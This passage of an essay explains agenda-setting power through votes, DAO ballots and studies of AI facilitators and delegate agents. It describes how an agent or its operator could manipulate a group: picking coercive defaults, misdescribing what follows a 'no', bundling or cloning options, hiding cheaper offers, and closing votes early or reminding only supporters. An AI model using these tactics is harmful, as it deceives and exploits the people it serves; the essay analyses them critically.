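Comparing all the states avoids relying on one reform. Hamm describes a 2013 study in which Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman used surveys, including one of legislative clerks, to find out who could block bills in the 99 state legislative chambers. Majority parties had significantly lower roll rates where their leaders could stop a bill in committee and again on its way to the floor. States choose their own rules, so a disciplined party might both give its leaders these powers and lose less often. Krehbiel's objection applies less here, though, because it explains why the majority's roll rate is low in general, not why it varies with the rules.

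If gatekeepers protect every existing law that lies between the chamber's median and their own favourite, fewer laws should change where they have this power. *Stalemate in the States* finds that states with partisan control of the agenda did change policy less, even after accounting for how far apart the other people who had to agree to a new law were.

*Crossing Over* studies a legislature where the parties' numbers on the floor shifted by chance, because nearly a tenth of the members died within one session. Control of the floor affected both which questions came up and how members voted. The effect on voting is a problem for all research on roll rates, including Krehbiel's, because researchers infer what members want from their votes, and those votes are a poor measure if members vote differently under different leaders.

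Studies of individual gatekeepers have similar findings. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler observed that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and Alexander Fouirnaies found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) cite both findings in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of their work on real-time proposals. Chairs can also draft bills and bargain with colleagues, so gatekeeping may not explain all of their influence.

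Donations at least don't depend on what happens in recorded votes. Fouirnaies and Hall found that when a legislature's leadership changes, interest groups move large amounts of money to the new leaders. Donors evidently value the office, though they may be paying for help in passing bills as much as for help in blocking them.

### An agent that stops unless its owners approve

An agent that says "approve this plan, or I stop" can let the operator get more money than one that would carry on with last month's budget, even though it looks cautious because nothing happens without its owners' consent. If stopping means no cleaning at all, the default is €0 and the operator can get €100. If the agent would instead carry on with last month's €40, the operator can get only €60. Oregon's safety net worked on the same principle.

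The default in the formula is what would actually happen after a "no", including anything the owners can arrange for themselves. If Ana can hire a cleaner for €50 in five minutes, the default is effectively €50 and the operator has no power to raise the budget. The default is much worse if only the agent has the cleaner's number and the front-door code. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to the barriers that keep others from offering an alternative, and an agent's owners may build such barriers themselves as they hand over more of their affairs to it.

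Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter cannot choose the default, but an operator often can, by choosing when to hold the vote. Before work on the roof begins, a vote to stop leaves the old roof in place. Once the roofer has taken off the tiles, a vote to stop leaves the attic open to the rain, and neighbours who would have refused a €12,000 roof a week earlier may now approve it. The highest price the operator can get approved is then roughly what another roofer would charge to finish the job, plus the cost of the delay.

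The owners' beliefs about what follows a "no" matter as much as the facts. If the agent would carry on at €40 a month after a "no", but the neighbours think it would spend only €10, they will approve €90 instead of €60. In Oregon, voters made this kind of mistake about money that the state was already paying. An agent that writes the question usually also describes what will happen if the answer is no, so a misleading or incomplete description can help its operator as much as a worse default would.

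Using last month's budget as the default also has a drawback. Suppose the first month's default is €20 and the neighbours approve €80. That €80 becomes the new default, so the operator never needs to ask again, and the neighbours keep paying it even though Ana and Ben would both vote to cut it. Resetting the default to zero every month would be worse, because the operator could then get €100. With a default of €50, the operator could get nothing extra, but somebody would have to know that the median voter wants €50.

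The owners could treat narrow wins as a warning sign, because a well-informed operator that pushes them to their limit should win narrowly, much as Oregon's superintendents did. Votes in DAOs are much less close. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, cite a study of the lending platform Compound in which proposals received 88.6% of the vote on average. Proposers there may be asking for less than they could get, or weak proposals may never reach a vote. But large majorities don't rule out a powerful setter. A setter wins easily if its favourite is well within what voters will accept, and an operator that is content with a budget of €70 never holds a vote.

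## How splitting, bundling or duplicating questions changes the result

An operator that would lose a vote can sometimes win by asking a different question. In the cleaning vote, the neighbours voted on a single amount, but most tasks can be put to voters as one question or several, and whoever writes the ballot decides which.

### Voting on the reasons for a decision

Suppose a supplier has offered the neighbours new windows, and the agent needs to know whether to pay the deposit. All three agree that it should pay if the supplier is reliable and the budget is sufficient, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

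| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the budget sufficient? | Should the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent doesn't pay if it asks the neighbours whether to pay, but it does if it asks them about the supplier and the budget and works out the decision from their answers. The results differ because the majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each neighbour's are consistent.

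The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in the 1980s for courts with several judges, where a different majority can support each element of a claim even though most of the judges reject the claim itself. Philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other voting rules have the same problem. When questions are linked in this way, no rule can at once accept every combination of consistent individual views, give everyone equal weight, settle each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

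Asking only about the payment avoids the contradiction, but a "no" gives the agent little idea of what to do next. Most neighbours trust this supplier, so they may not want another one, and most think there is enough money.

Asking only about the reasons can produce a decision that very few voters support. If there are two conditions and both pass, at least one voter must favour the payment, because fewer than half of the voters rejected each condition and so the two groups can't include everybody. With three conditions, there may be no voter who favours the payment. Suppose the three neighbours must also agree that the old windows need replacing, and each of them doubts a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, and the agent pays a deposit that all three neighbours oppose.

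The setter can also choose which reasons to ask about. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although two of its three members think they won't. The chair drops that question and asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would raise prices. One doubter expects growth but doesn't think it would raise prices, and the other thinks it would but doesn't expect growth. The third member says yes to both questions, so both pass by two to one. Together they imply that prices will rise, which most of the board rejects.

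### When earlier answers bind later ones

Now suppose the house needs new gutters, new windows and a new boiler. The repair fund can pay for any two of these, but all three would require a levy on the owners.

| | Gutters? | Windows? | Boiler? | Levy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

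Each neighbour has a plan that the fund can pay for, but a majority wants each of the three jobs and everybody opposes the levy needed to pay for all three. If the agent asks the questions one at a time and treats each answer as final, the first three answers settle the fourth. The neighbours go without a boiler if that question comes last. If the levy comes last, the agent has already committed to three jobs and has to collect it. Whoever sets the order of the questions therefore chooses which majority to overrule.

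This adapts an example from a 2002 working paper by Christian List, in which a government votes separately on education, health and defence spending and then has to raise taxes, which all its members oppose. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), List calls a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of the questions. If earlier answers bind later ones, two orders can lead to opposite answers to a question exactly when some of the group's views imply yes and others no. A group that gives everyone equal weight, allows any consistent views and insists on answering every question cannot rule this out, whatever threshold it uses for a yes.

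Path dependence also gives voters a reason to misstate their views. Suppose the agent asks about the levy, the gutters, the windows and then the boiler, and Chloe cares most about the boiler. If she votes honestly for the windows, which she also wants, they pass and use up the money. If she votes against them, they fail and the boiler passes. List proved that under majority voting, no voter acting alone can gain by misstating their views if the order of the questions makes no difference and people prefer outcomes closer to their own views.

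The order of questions can lead even a single person to opposite conclusions. In another of List's examples, somebody believes that compulsory national service reduces crime and that this would justify it, but also that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that this freedom rules out compulsory service. This person will support national service if they consider crime first and oppose it if they consider freedom first. Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how a problem is presented. A person who notices the contradiction can resolve it by giving up one of the beliefs, but the three neighbours can't do this because none of them holds contradictory views.

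A higher threshold for each answer can keep the group's answers consistent. With *m* questions, the group adopts an answer only if more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters give it, or more than three quarters for the four questions above. If four answers each pass, fewer than a quarter of the voters disagree with each one, so at least one voter agrees with all four. That voter's views are consistent, so the group's answers are too. The order of the questions then can't turn a yes into a no, although it may still affect whether a question gets an answer. With ten questions, however, a tenth of the voters can block any answer, and in a group of three a single person can.

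Simple majority voting gives consistent answers if the voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the median voter in the line, so its answers are as consistent as that voter's. Ana, Ben and Chloe can't form such a line, because each is the only opponent of one job and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

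### The cost of a procedure that no choice of questions can manipulate

Dietrich worked out what conditions a voting procedure must meet for the choice of questions not to affect the result. The weakest protection he considers ensures only that adding or removing other questions can't change the answers to those on the ballot. This requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on what voters think about that question. Majority voting meets this requirement, but it can give contradictory answers, and it doesn't protect conclusions that follow from the ballot without appearing on it, which are the kind the central bank's chair exploited.

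Stronger protection has serious drawbacks. The table applies to groups that always reach a complete and consistent set of answers. The last two rows also require the group to adopt any set of answers that every member gives.

| What the setter cannot reverse | What this costs |
|---|---|
| Any answer, whether it is on the ballot or only implied | With two or more questions, either one person always decides or the result is always the same |
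| Answers on the ballot, and any conclusion that all voters share | One person always decides, unless there are at most two questions or the questions are nested |
| Only answers on the ballot | One person always decides if the questions are very closely linked, as when a group ranks three or more options |

Questions are nested if they form a chain in which each yes implies the next. "Should we spend at least €100?", "at least €70?" and "at least €50?" are nested, because anyone who says yes to €100 must also say yes to the other two. Each voter says yes up to some amount and no above it, so majority voting gives the median voter's answers. The setter can leave an amount off the list, but can't reverse an answer by adding or removing other amounts.

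These theorems show only that no acceptable procedure is safe for every combination of views. In practice, the choice of questions may make no difference. If more than half of the neighbours agree on the supplier, the budget and the payment, majority voting produces their answers however the agent divides the questions.

Nagai and Ono (2026) proved in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* that questions about what must or may be true can also be linked so closely that only a dictatorship meets similar conditions. Asking them instead of questions about what is true is therefore not a general solution.

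### Packages that nobody voted for

Separate votes can produce a combination nobody asked for, even when the answers don't contradict each other. If the repair fund could pay for all three jobs, the agent would do all three, although each neighbour had asked for only two. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the package chosen by separate majorities can be the one with the fewest votes. The voting cycles described earlier are a special case of this. If the neighbours vote on each pair of roof options, the three majority answers form a cycle that matches nobody's ranking.

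With four questions, voting on each one separately can produce the opposite of the most popular package. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker give an example with 11 voters in an earlier version of the paper, and it also works for four purchases. Eight voters each want three of the four items, with each item left out by two of them, and the other three voters want nothing. Every item passes by six votes to five, so the agent buys all four. Nobody voted for that package, while "buy nothing" has three votes, more than any other package.

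This result may still be acceptable. The eight voters who wanted three items may be happy with four, and Brams and colleagues stress that most voters may still prefer a package with no first-choice votes to the popular ones. But *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that every package close to the winner can also have no votes. Suppose five owners vote on five jobs that cost €2,000 each. Each owner wants three jobs, and each job has three supporters, so all five pass. The agent spends €10,000, although every owner wanted to spend €6,000.

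Brams and colleagues looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters decided on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No voter had chosen the winning side on all 28, which is not very surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations. The results for three related proposals to borrow money for the environment are stronger evidence of the paradox. About 26% of voters supported all three and 25% opposed all three, but the county approved the first and third and rejected the second. Fewer than 6% had voted for that combination, which came fifth out of eight.

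Legislatures can produce similar results. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both. Most Democrats supported the budget and most Republicans the trade agreement.

A setter who combines questions can get things approved that would fail separately. Bundling helped the operator with real-time control sell its premium service, but it can also work in a single vote. Suppose a greenhouse and a bicycle rack cost €300 each, shared equally among the three neighbours. Only Ana wants the greenhouse, which is worth €250 to her, and only Ben wants the rack, which is worth €250 to him. In separate votes, each fails by two to one. If the agent offers both together, each neighbour pays €200, Ana and Ben each gain €50, and the package passes. Chloe pays €200 for nothing, and the group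 spends €600 on things worth €500 to its members. An operator that earns commission would combine the questions, while one that wanted to avoid the work would keep them separate.

Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters choose directly among packages of answers. Three yes-or-no questions produce only eight packages, but ten produce 1,024. Somebody would have to shorten a list that long, which would give the power back to an agenda setter.

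### Listing the same option twice

Listing an option twice can make it lose even when most people want it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a group choosing a restaurant. In a vote between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, 52% prefer the Chinese one. Then somebody lists its two floors as separate options. Half of its supporters rank one floor first and half the other, so each floor gets 26%. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group goes to the Indian restaurant with 48%.

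The two floors are clones, near-identical options that every voter ranks next to each other. The effect of adding a clone depends on how the votes are counted. Under the Borda count, with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second one point and the third none. Suppose the setter leaves the Chinese restaurant as one option but lists two tables at the Indian restaurant, and everybody slightly prefers the table by the window:

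| | Points from the 48% who want Indian food | Points from the 52% who want Chinese food | Total per 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, by the window | 96 | 52 | 148 |
| Chinese | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| Indian, by the door | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The Indian restaurant wins again, this time because of its clone. Every voter ranks the window table above the table by the door, which earns the window table a point from each of them. So whoever sets the options can make one lose by duplicating it when only first choices count, or make it win under the Borda count by adding a slightly worse copy. Neither trick works here with head-to-head majority votes, because 52% prefer Chinese food to any table at the Indian restaurant. Some other voting rules are also designed to resist clones.

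Conitzer and colleagues think clones matter more for AI than for restaurants, because a chatbot may often produce two nearly identical answers to the same question. Some standard methods of training language models on human preferences also implicitly use the Borda count. An agent that drafts ten proposals could therefore split a majority by accident, such as by writing nine versions of a popular plan and one version of its rival. Botto has a similar weakness if fans of one style spread their points over many similar images while fans of another put theirs on a single image.

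### Withdrawing an option that was going to lose

An option can change which of the others wins even if it isn't a clone of any of them. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, studied elections in which candidates decide whether to run. They proved that with at least three candidates, if a procedure elects any candidate whom every voter ranks first, and no single voter always decides, then a candidate who can't win can sometimes change the winner by entering or leaving. The same reasoning applies to proposals and the people who make them, so a rule that meets these conditions may resist clones, but losing proposals can still change its result.

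In the original roof vote, the neighbours choose first between doing nothing and the patch, then between the winner and the replacement. If they all look ahead, the patch wins. But suppose Chloe had proposed the replacement, her favourite, and now withdraws it. That leaves only the vote between doing nothing and the patch, which doing nothing wins by two to one. Chloe prefers that result to the patch, so she gains by withdrawing her own favourite.

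A seller can use the same trick at the voters' expense. In the earlier example with four options, all three neighbours prefer a €10,000 roof to the same roof for €12,000. Suppose one roofer could offer both. The neighbours vote first between the patch and the €12,000 roof, then between the winner and doing nothing, and they look ahead to later votes when they choose. If the roofer also offers the €10,000 roof, it enters the voting last.

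| What the roofer offers | What foresighted neighbours choose |
|---|---|
| Both roofs | The patch |
| Only the €12,000 roof | The €12,000 roof |

If the expensive roof is the only new roof on offer, Ben and Chloe know that the patch would lose to doing nothing in the last vote. They prefer the expensive roof to a leak, so they vote for it. If the cheap roof is also on offer, it would beat both the expensive roof and doing nothing in the last vote, and only the patch could beat it. Ana and Ben therefore make sure that the patch reaches the last vote. The roofer earns more by hiding the cheaper offer, because the group then buys the expensive roof instead of choosing the patch.

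Looking ahead doesn't protect voters from someone who keeps a better option off the ballot. The 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* has an example with the same pattern of rankings. In it, candidates decide whether to run, and the winner is worse for every voter than a candidate who stayed out. But if there is a Condorcet winner, withdrawing a losing option doesn't change the result under the amendment procedure, because the Condorcet winner still beats every option that remains.

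### Tasks with many steps

An agent that breaks a task into steps creates many chances to split a decision. Suppose a renovation takes ten steps, all essential, and 80% of the owners approve each one. If their objections are independent, only about 11% approve of all ten, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If the same fifth of the owners objects every time, 80% support the whole plan. In a group of ten, each owner could object to a different step, so that every step has 90% support but nobody supports the whole plan.

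These cases can't be told apart from the totals for each step. Brams and colleagues could check the Los Angeles result only because they had records of individual ballots. If the company that runs an agent has such records too, as it may, it can see how many people support the whole plan, while the owners see only that each of the ten steps won a comfortable majority.

Earlier answers also constrain later ones more when an agent acts between votes than they do in ordinary voting. List gives the difficulty of reversing a decision as one reason for letting earlier answers stand, and the agent's actions make its earlier decisions harder to reverse. It may ask about the gutters, the windows and the boiler before the levy because builders need instructions before anyone sends a bill. The neighbours then face a levy that none of them wanted, even if nobody planned that outcome. A vote on the whole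 plan at the start would have revealed the problem.

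## How ballot layout and the proposer's own vote sway voters

Once the options are fixed, somebody still decides which one comes first on the ballot and whether voters can see who wrote the proposal and how others have voted. Voters with firm views can ignore these details, but many people have no firm view on a roofer's quote or a lending platform's interest rate, and they may look to the ballot for a hint.

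### What a DAO ballot shows

Many DAOs vote on a website called Snapshot. The proposer writes the options, puts them in order and can vote like any other member. Unless the DAO changes the settings, the ballot shows the proposer's identity, every vote so far and the running tally. Late voters can see which option the proposer backs and how far ahead or behind it is.

Balietti and colleagues analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals from October 2020 to November 2023, with about 51 million votes. For each option, they recorded its share of the voting power, its place in the list, whether it expressed approval, and whether the proposer had voted for it. They identified approval using a list of keywords in several languages and checked a sample of 590 proposals against the judgement of 375 paid online workers.

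These features tend to occur together. The first option got 70% of the voting power on average, but it was often a "yes", and in 73% of the cases where the proposer's choice is known, it was also the proposer's pick. Balietti and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how an option's share differs when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The model controls for the number of options, the length of their wording and the voting system, among other things. It also controls for lasting differences between DAOs, so a DAO whose members approve everything doesn't distort the result.

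Options that the proposer had voted for received a share of the vote 58.8 percentage points higher than similar options the proposer had not voted for. Options expressing approval led others by 27.1 points, and options listed first led those listed second by 7.7 points. Balietti and colleagues call these differences "biases", but they mean only that these features are correlated with support, not that one causes the other.

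### The author's own tokens

Part of a proposer's advantage comes from their own vote. Suppose Ana belongs to a DAO and holds 30 of its 100 tokens. She proposes a new logo and votes for it, and the other members cast 40 tokens for it and 30 against. The logo wins by 70% to 30%, a lead of 40 points. Without Ana's tokens, it would have won by 57% to 43%, a lead of 14 points.

Balietti and colleagues did the same subtraction for proposals on which both the author and somebody else had voted. The advantage of the author's pick fell from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about a third of it came from the authors' own tokens and two thirds from other voters. They also split the proposals by where the author's pick stood and whether it expressed approval:

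| The author's pick | Advantage with the author's votes | Advantage without them |
|---|---|---|
| All picks | 45.6 points | 29.7 points |
| First in the list | 57.5 points | 42.4 points |
| Lower in the list | 34.0 points | 17.6 points |
| Approves the proposal | 55.5 points | 45.4 points |
| Does not express approval | 43.9 points | 27.6 points |

The proposer's pick did more than twice as well among the other voters when it was listed first. Balietti and colleagues think the top position makes the proposer's endorsement more prominent. But proposers choose the order, and they may list their pick first when they already expect it to win.

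A few large holders can't account for the overall pattern. When Balietti and colleagues counted votes instead of tokens, the author's advantage in the main sample was still 57.6 points.

The advantage for the proposer's pick was much smaller in large votes. In the DAOs that run the biggest financial platforms, that pick gained 27 to 33 points. Balietti and colleagues suggest that members with more at stake study the proposals themselves and rely less on the proposer. That is plausible, but a proposer's own tokens also make up a smaller share of a large vote, which would reduce the advantage even if the proposer influenced other voters just as much.

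Leaving out proposals with fewer than two votes also reduced the advantage, from 58.8 points to 39.7. About a quarter of the options in the main sample belonged to such proposals. When the author is the only voter, the author's pick gets 100% and every other option gets nothing. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to groups where several people vote, though it still includes the author's own tokens.

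### Influence, deference or screening

One possible reason other voters side with the author is a bandwagon effect, in which people see an early vote and join it. The timing of votes is consistent with this. On proposals with at least ten voters, the author voted first in 54.2% of cases and before half of the other participants in 83.5%. Most authors therefore can't simply have looked at the tally and joined the winning side, though they could still have learned what others wanted from a discussion beforehand.

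Voters may also defer to the proposer because the proposer knows more. If Ana proposes a boiler after a week of comparing them and Ben has no idea which to buy, copying her vote may serve him better than guessing. This can lead to good decisions, but it gives Ana power beyond her own vote. Whoever decides whether the ballot shows her choice also has some control over what the group buys, because seeing it can change Ben's vote without changing what he wants.

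Proposers may also win votes because they drop weak proposals beforehand, in which case neither explanation is needed. Suppose Ana mentions each idea to Ben first and puts it on the ballot only if he likes it. Each of her proposals then gets at least two of the three votes, even if nobody looks at how she voted. Many DAOs discuss ideas in forums and hold informal polls before a vote, which would have the same effect.

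The figures for approving options fit this account. In the largest financial DAOs, where such discussion is common, approving options had an advantage of 45 to 52 points, compared with 27.1 in the main sample. Among proposals whose author voted, the advantage was only 7.7 points. Much of the apparent general preference for saying yes is therefore associated with the author's own choice.

Screening explains less when members choose between, say, two logos, because dropping unpopular proposals doesn't explain why other voters prefer the same logo as the author. When the author's pick did not express approval, it still had a 27.6-point advantage among other voters. This doesn't prove influence, because authors may share their community's tastes, and the keywords used to identify approvals may have missed some with unusual wording.

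The data therefore can't show how many votes would change if the ballot hid the author's choice. To find out, somebody would have to hide it from some voters at random and compare their votes with everyone else's.

### Ballot order by lottery

California has run something close to such an experiment on the order of options since 1975. Until then, the state put incumbents first on most statewide ballots. After the state's Supreme Court struck down that rule, the legislature introduced a lottery. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the resulting sequence sets the order of the candidates in the first of 80 districts. In each following district, the candidate at the top moves to the bottom, so every candidate comes first somewhere.

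Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. They found that ballot order had no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections. In primaries, where every candidate on a ballot belongs to the same party, major-party candidates typically gained one to three percentage points from being listed first, and candidates in nonpartisan races gained two to three. These effects are small, but they might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

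Ho and Imai attribute this to the effort of reading a ballot. A voter who knows little about the candidates may stop at the first acceptable name, while a party label gives her a reason to look further. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used random ballot order in more than 29,000 Californian local elections and again found that candidates gained from being listed first. Non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones.

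The options put to an agent's voters usually carry no party label, so primaries and nonpartisan races are a better guide than general elections. Results from those races suggest that listing the operator's preferred option first might gain it a few points, enough to decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. The DAO estimate of 7.7 points is higher but less reliable, because the order of the options was not randomized.

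Ballot layout can still sway voters when they rank the options. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* reports, from surveys and elections held in 2022, that particular positions seem to matter less on ranked ballots. But some voters rank in patterns that follow the layout, which can affect the result even when the order is fully random.

### Why company managers win the close votes

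Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, much as in a DAO, and a company's managers make most of the proposals. Managers nearly always win, which could again be due to screening. Listokin (2007), in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones*, looked for evidence that screening could not explain.

Listokin studied votes from 1997 to 2004 at more than 2,700 American companies. Managers' proposals got about 83% support on average. Among the proposals that needed a simple majority of the votes cast, 47 got between 50% and 51%, while only five got between 49% and 50%. Within three points of the threshold, managers won 100 votes and lost 15. He put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a billion.

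Screening would not produce a jump at exactly 50%. Suppose managers submit only proposals that they expect to get about 55%. When they overestimate support by about five points, the result is about as likely to be 49.5% as 50.5%. Managers usually submit the final proposal weeks before the vote, and many shareholders vote in the last few days, so nobody can predict the result to within a point. Something must happen during the vote that turns narrow defeats into narrow wins.

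Managers can sway a shareholder vote in several ways. The person who counts the votes usually works for them, so they can follow the running tally while their opponents can't. They can also spend company money to find more supporters and postpone the end of the vote. At Peerless Systems, managers who were about to lose a vote on new shares adjourned it, contacted shareholders who were likely to support them, and won. A Delaware court held that this breached their duty to shareholders unless they had a compelling justification.

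Votes on shareholders' own proposals show no such jump. Most of those proposals are not binding, so managers have little reason to fight for the last few votes. Listokin could not tell how much of the gap came from campaigning, favours to big shareholders or selective vote counting, and he had little direct evidence of the favours or the selective counting. Babenko, Choi and Sen later estimated that the outcome was changed for about 65% of managers' proposals heading for a narrow defeat, and they identified adjournments and selective campaigning as two of the methods.

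If only the operator can see the running tally of an agent's vote, and it can also decide when the vote closes, it could send reminders only to likely supporters or end the vote as soon as its preferred option is ahead. Showing everyone the tally removes the operator's private knowledge, but may lead voters to back whichever option is leading.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Microsoft hosted an online chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and anyone who wanted to play. The crowd played whichever move got the most votes, and four young players served as its advisers. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the site showed the advisers' recommendations together with Kasparov's latest move, and people then had until the next morning to vote.

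Voters could choose any legal move, so the advisers had no formal control over the agenda. Yet Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the moves that the advisers suggested. Most voters would therefore have had to think of any other move themselves.

The most influential adviser was Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. According to Bean's *Chess Dispute*, the crowd played her recommendation on 53 of the first 57 moves (93%). From move 10 to move 50 it followed her every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed with her.

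Krush's record is ambiguous in the same way as the DAO authors' record, because the crowd may have followed her or may have recognised good moves. She collected ideas from the public forum and from much stronger players, and published an analysis of the main possibilities, so the essay *Kasparov versus the World* describes her as a coordinator who brought together what the crowd knew. But one voter commented below the essay that by move 18 he had almost stopped reading the other advisers, because he knew whose move would win the vote.

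Krush's recommendation was missing on move 58. Kasparov's move had reached her late because of an email problem, and Microsoft did not post her reply, although she sent it while voting was still open. Two of the other advisers recommended moving the queen to the square e4, and one recommended f5, which Krush also wanted. The forum's analysts had concluded that e4 lost quickly, but the crowd chose it by 49% to 44%.

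Bean is sure that f5 would have won if her analysis had appeared. That seems likely, since a shift of three percentage points from one move to the other would have been enough. But this is only one round of voting, and the crowd had also rejected her advice on moves 51 and 52. Even with the missing advice, the crowd probably wouldn't have drawn the game, because later analysis showed that its position was already lost after move 54, when it had followed Krush's recommendation.

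People could also vote more than once. After claims that somebody had rigged move 51 this way, a forum member tested the system on move 53 and cast about 5% of the vote himself, for a move that gave away the queen. After move 58, angry forum members voted to give away the queen in protest, and that move got 66% of the vote. Citing ballot stuffing, Microsoft deleted all the votes for it, including those of people who had voted only once, and the game continued with another move.

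## What happens when the AI itself writes the options

The chess advisers swayed the crowd just by suggesting moves. An AI agent that serves a group can influence it in more ways, because the same program may collect people's wishes, summarise them, draft the options, interpret the result and decide when to call another vote. Botto's taste model only chooses among finished images, but a language model can write options that nobody in the group has thought of.

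### A facilitator without a vote

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can change a group's decision just by joining the conversation. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group went through three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, the members divided a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

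The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators that ran on three different AI models. The second, with 675 people, used one model and compared two facilitators, each with different instructions, with no facilitator. One summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first round's discussion, which left little room for improvement. But groups with a facilitator divided the money differently. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The average share in a round with three charities is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

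Nobody had told the facilitators to disfavour this charity. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated splits members had suggested, including unusual ones. If Ana mentions an odd split in passing and the facilitator repeats it to the group with exact figures, the split starts to look like a serious proposal. The shifts tended to be larger for charities that people disagreed about more.

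Parisi and colleagues designed the studies to measure agreement, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, the second study had 18 chances to find a difference. The result for the Global Fund for Women is too strong to dismiss easily as chance (*p* < 0.001), but a new study with the charity named in advance would be better evidence. That study would also need to show that an operator can choose the direction of the shift. So far, the experiment suggests only that a facilitator can change where a group's money goes.

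Participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared most about the outcome. Many said it made sure everyone was heard. But members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and right after each round people rated how well the group had heard them at 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. If an operator asked its users whether they liked the facilitator, the answers would be favorable but wouldn't show where the money went.

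### Agents that speak for absent users

People in the charity experiment could at least object to what the facilitator wrote, but users are mostly absent from Habermolt, a public platform described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes and regularly looks for group discussions that it judges it has enough information to join. The agent then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise resolves the cycle.

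The agents therefore supply the preferences as well as the options. In the formula from the beginning, they write the *P*s and part of *A*.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give an example in which the agent's interview questions change a person's position. A parent leans towards banning social media for children under 15 if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer.

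Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.75, where 1 is the maximum) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The gap may exist because users who sit through an interview have more distinctive views, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. But agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that some of what they wrote came from the language model rather than the user.

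Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them something their agent did that they might disagree with. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check because little depends on the outcome. If so, users might take more care with an agent that spends their money.

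Users made few corrections. Several toned down claims that their agents had made too strongly, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". The platform's instructions may have caused the overstatement, because they require agents to open with a clear claim and forbid phrases such as "however". Another user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, arguing that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

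The platform also has to decide how absent agents rank a statement that arrives after they have voted. It puts the new statement in the middle of each old ranking until the agent next checks in. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can decide the winner. Take the neighbours' original cycle, and suppose that Ana's agent adds a fourth option and ranks it first. The platform puts it second in Ben's and Chloe's rankings:

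| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | New option | Do nothing | Patch | Replace |
| Ben's | Patch | New option | Replace | Do nothing |
| Chloe's | Replace | New option | Do nothing | Patch |

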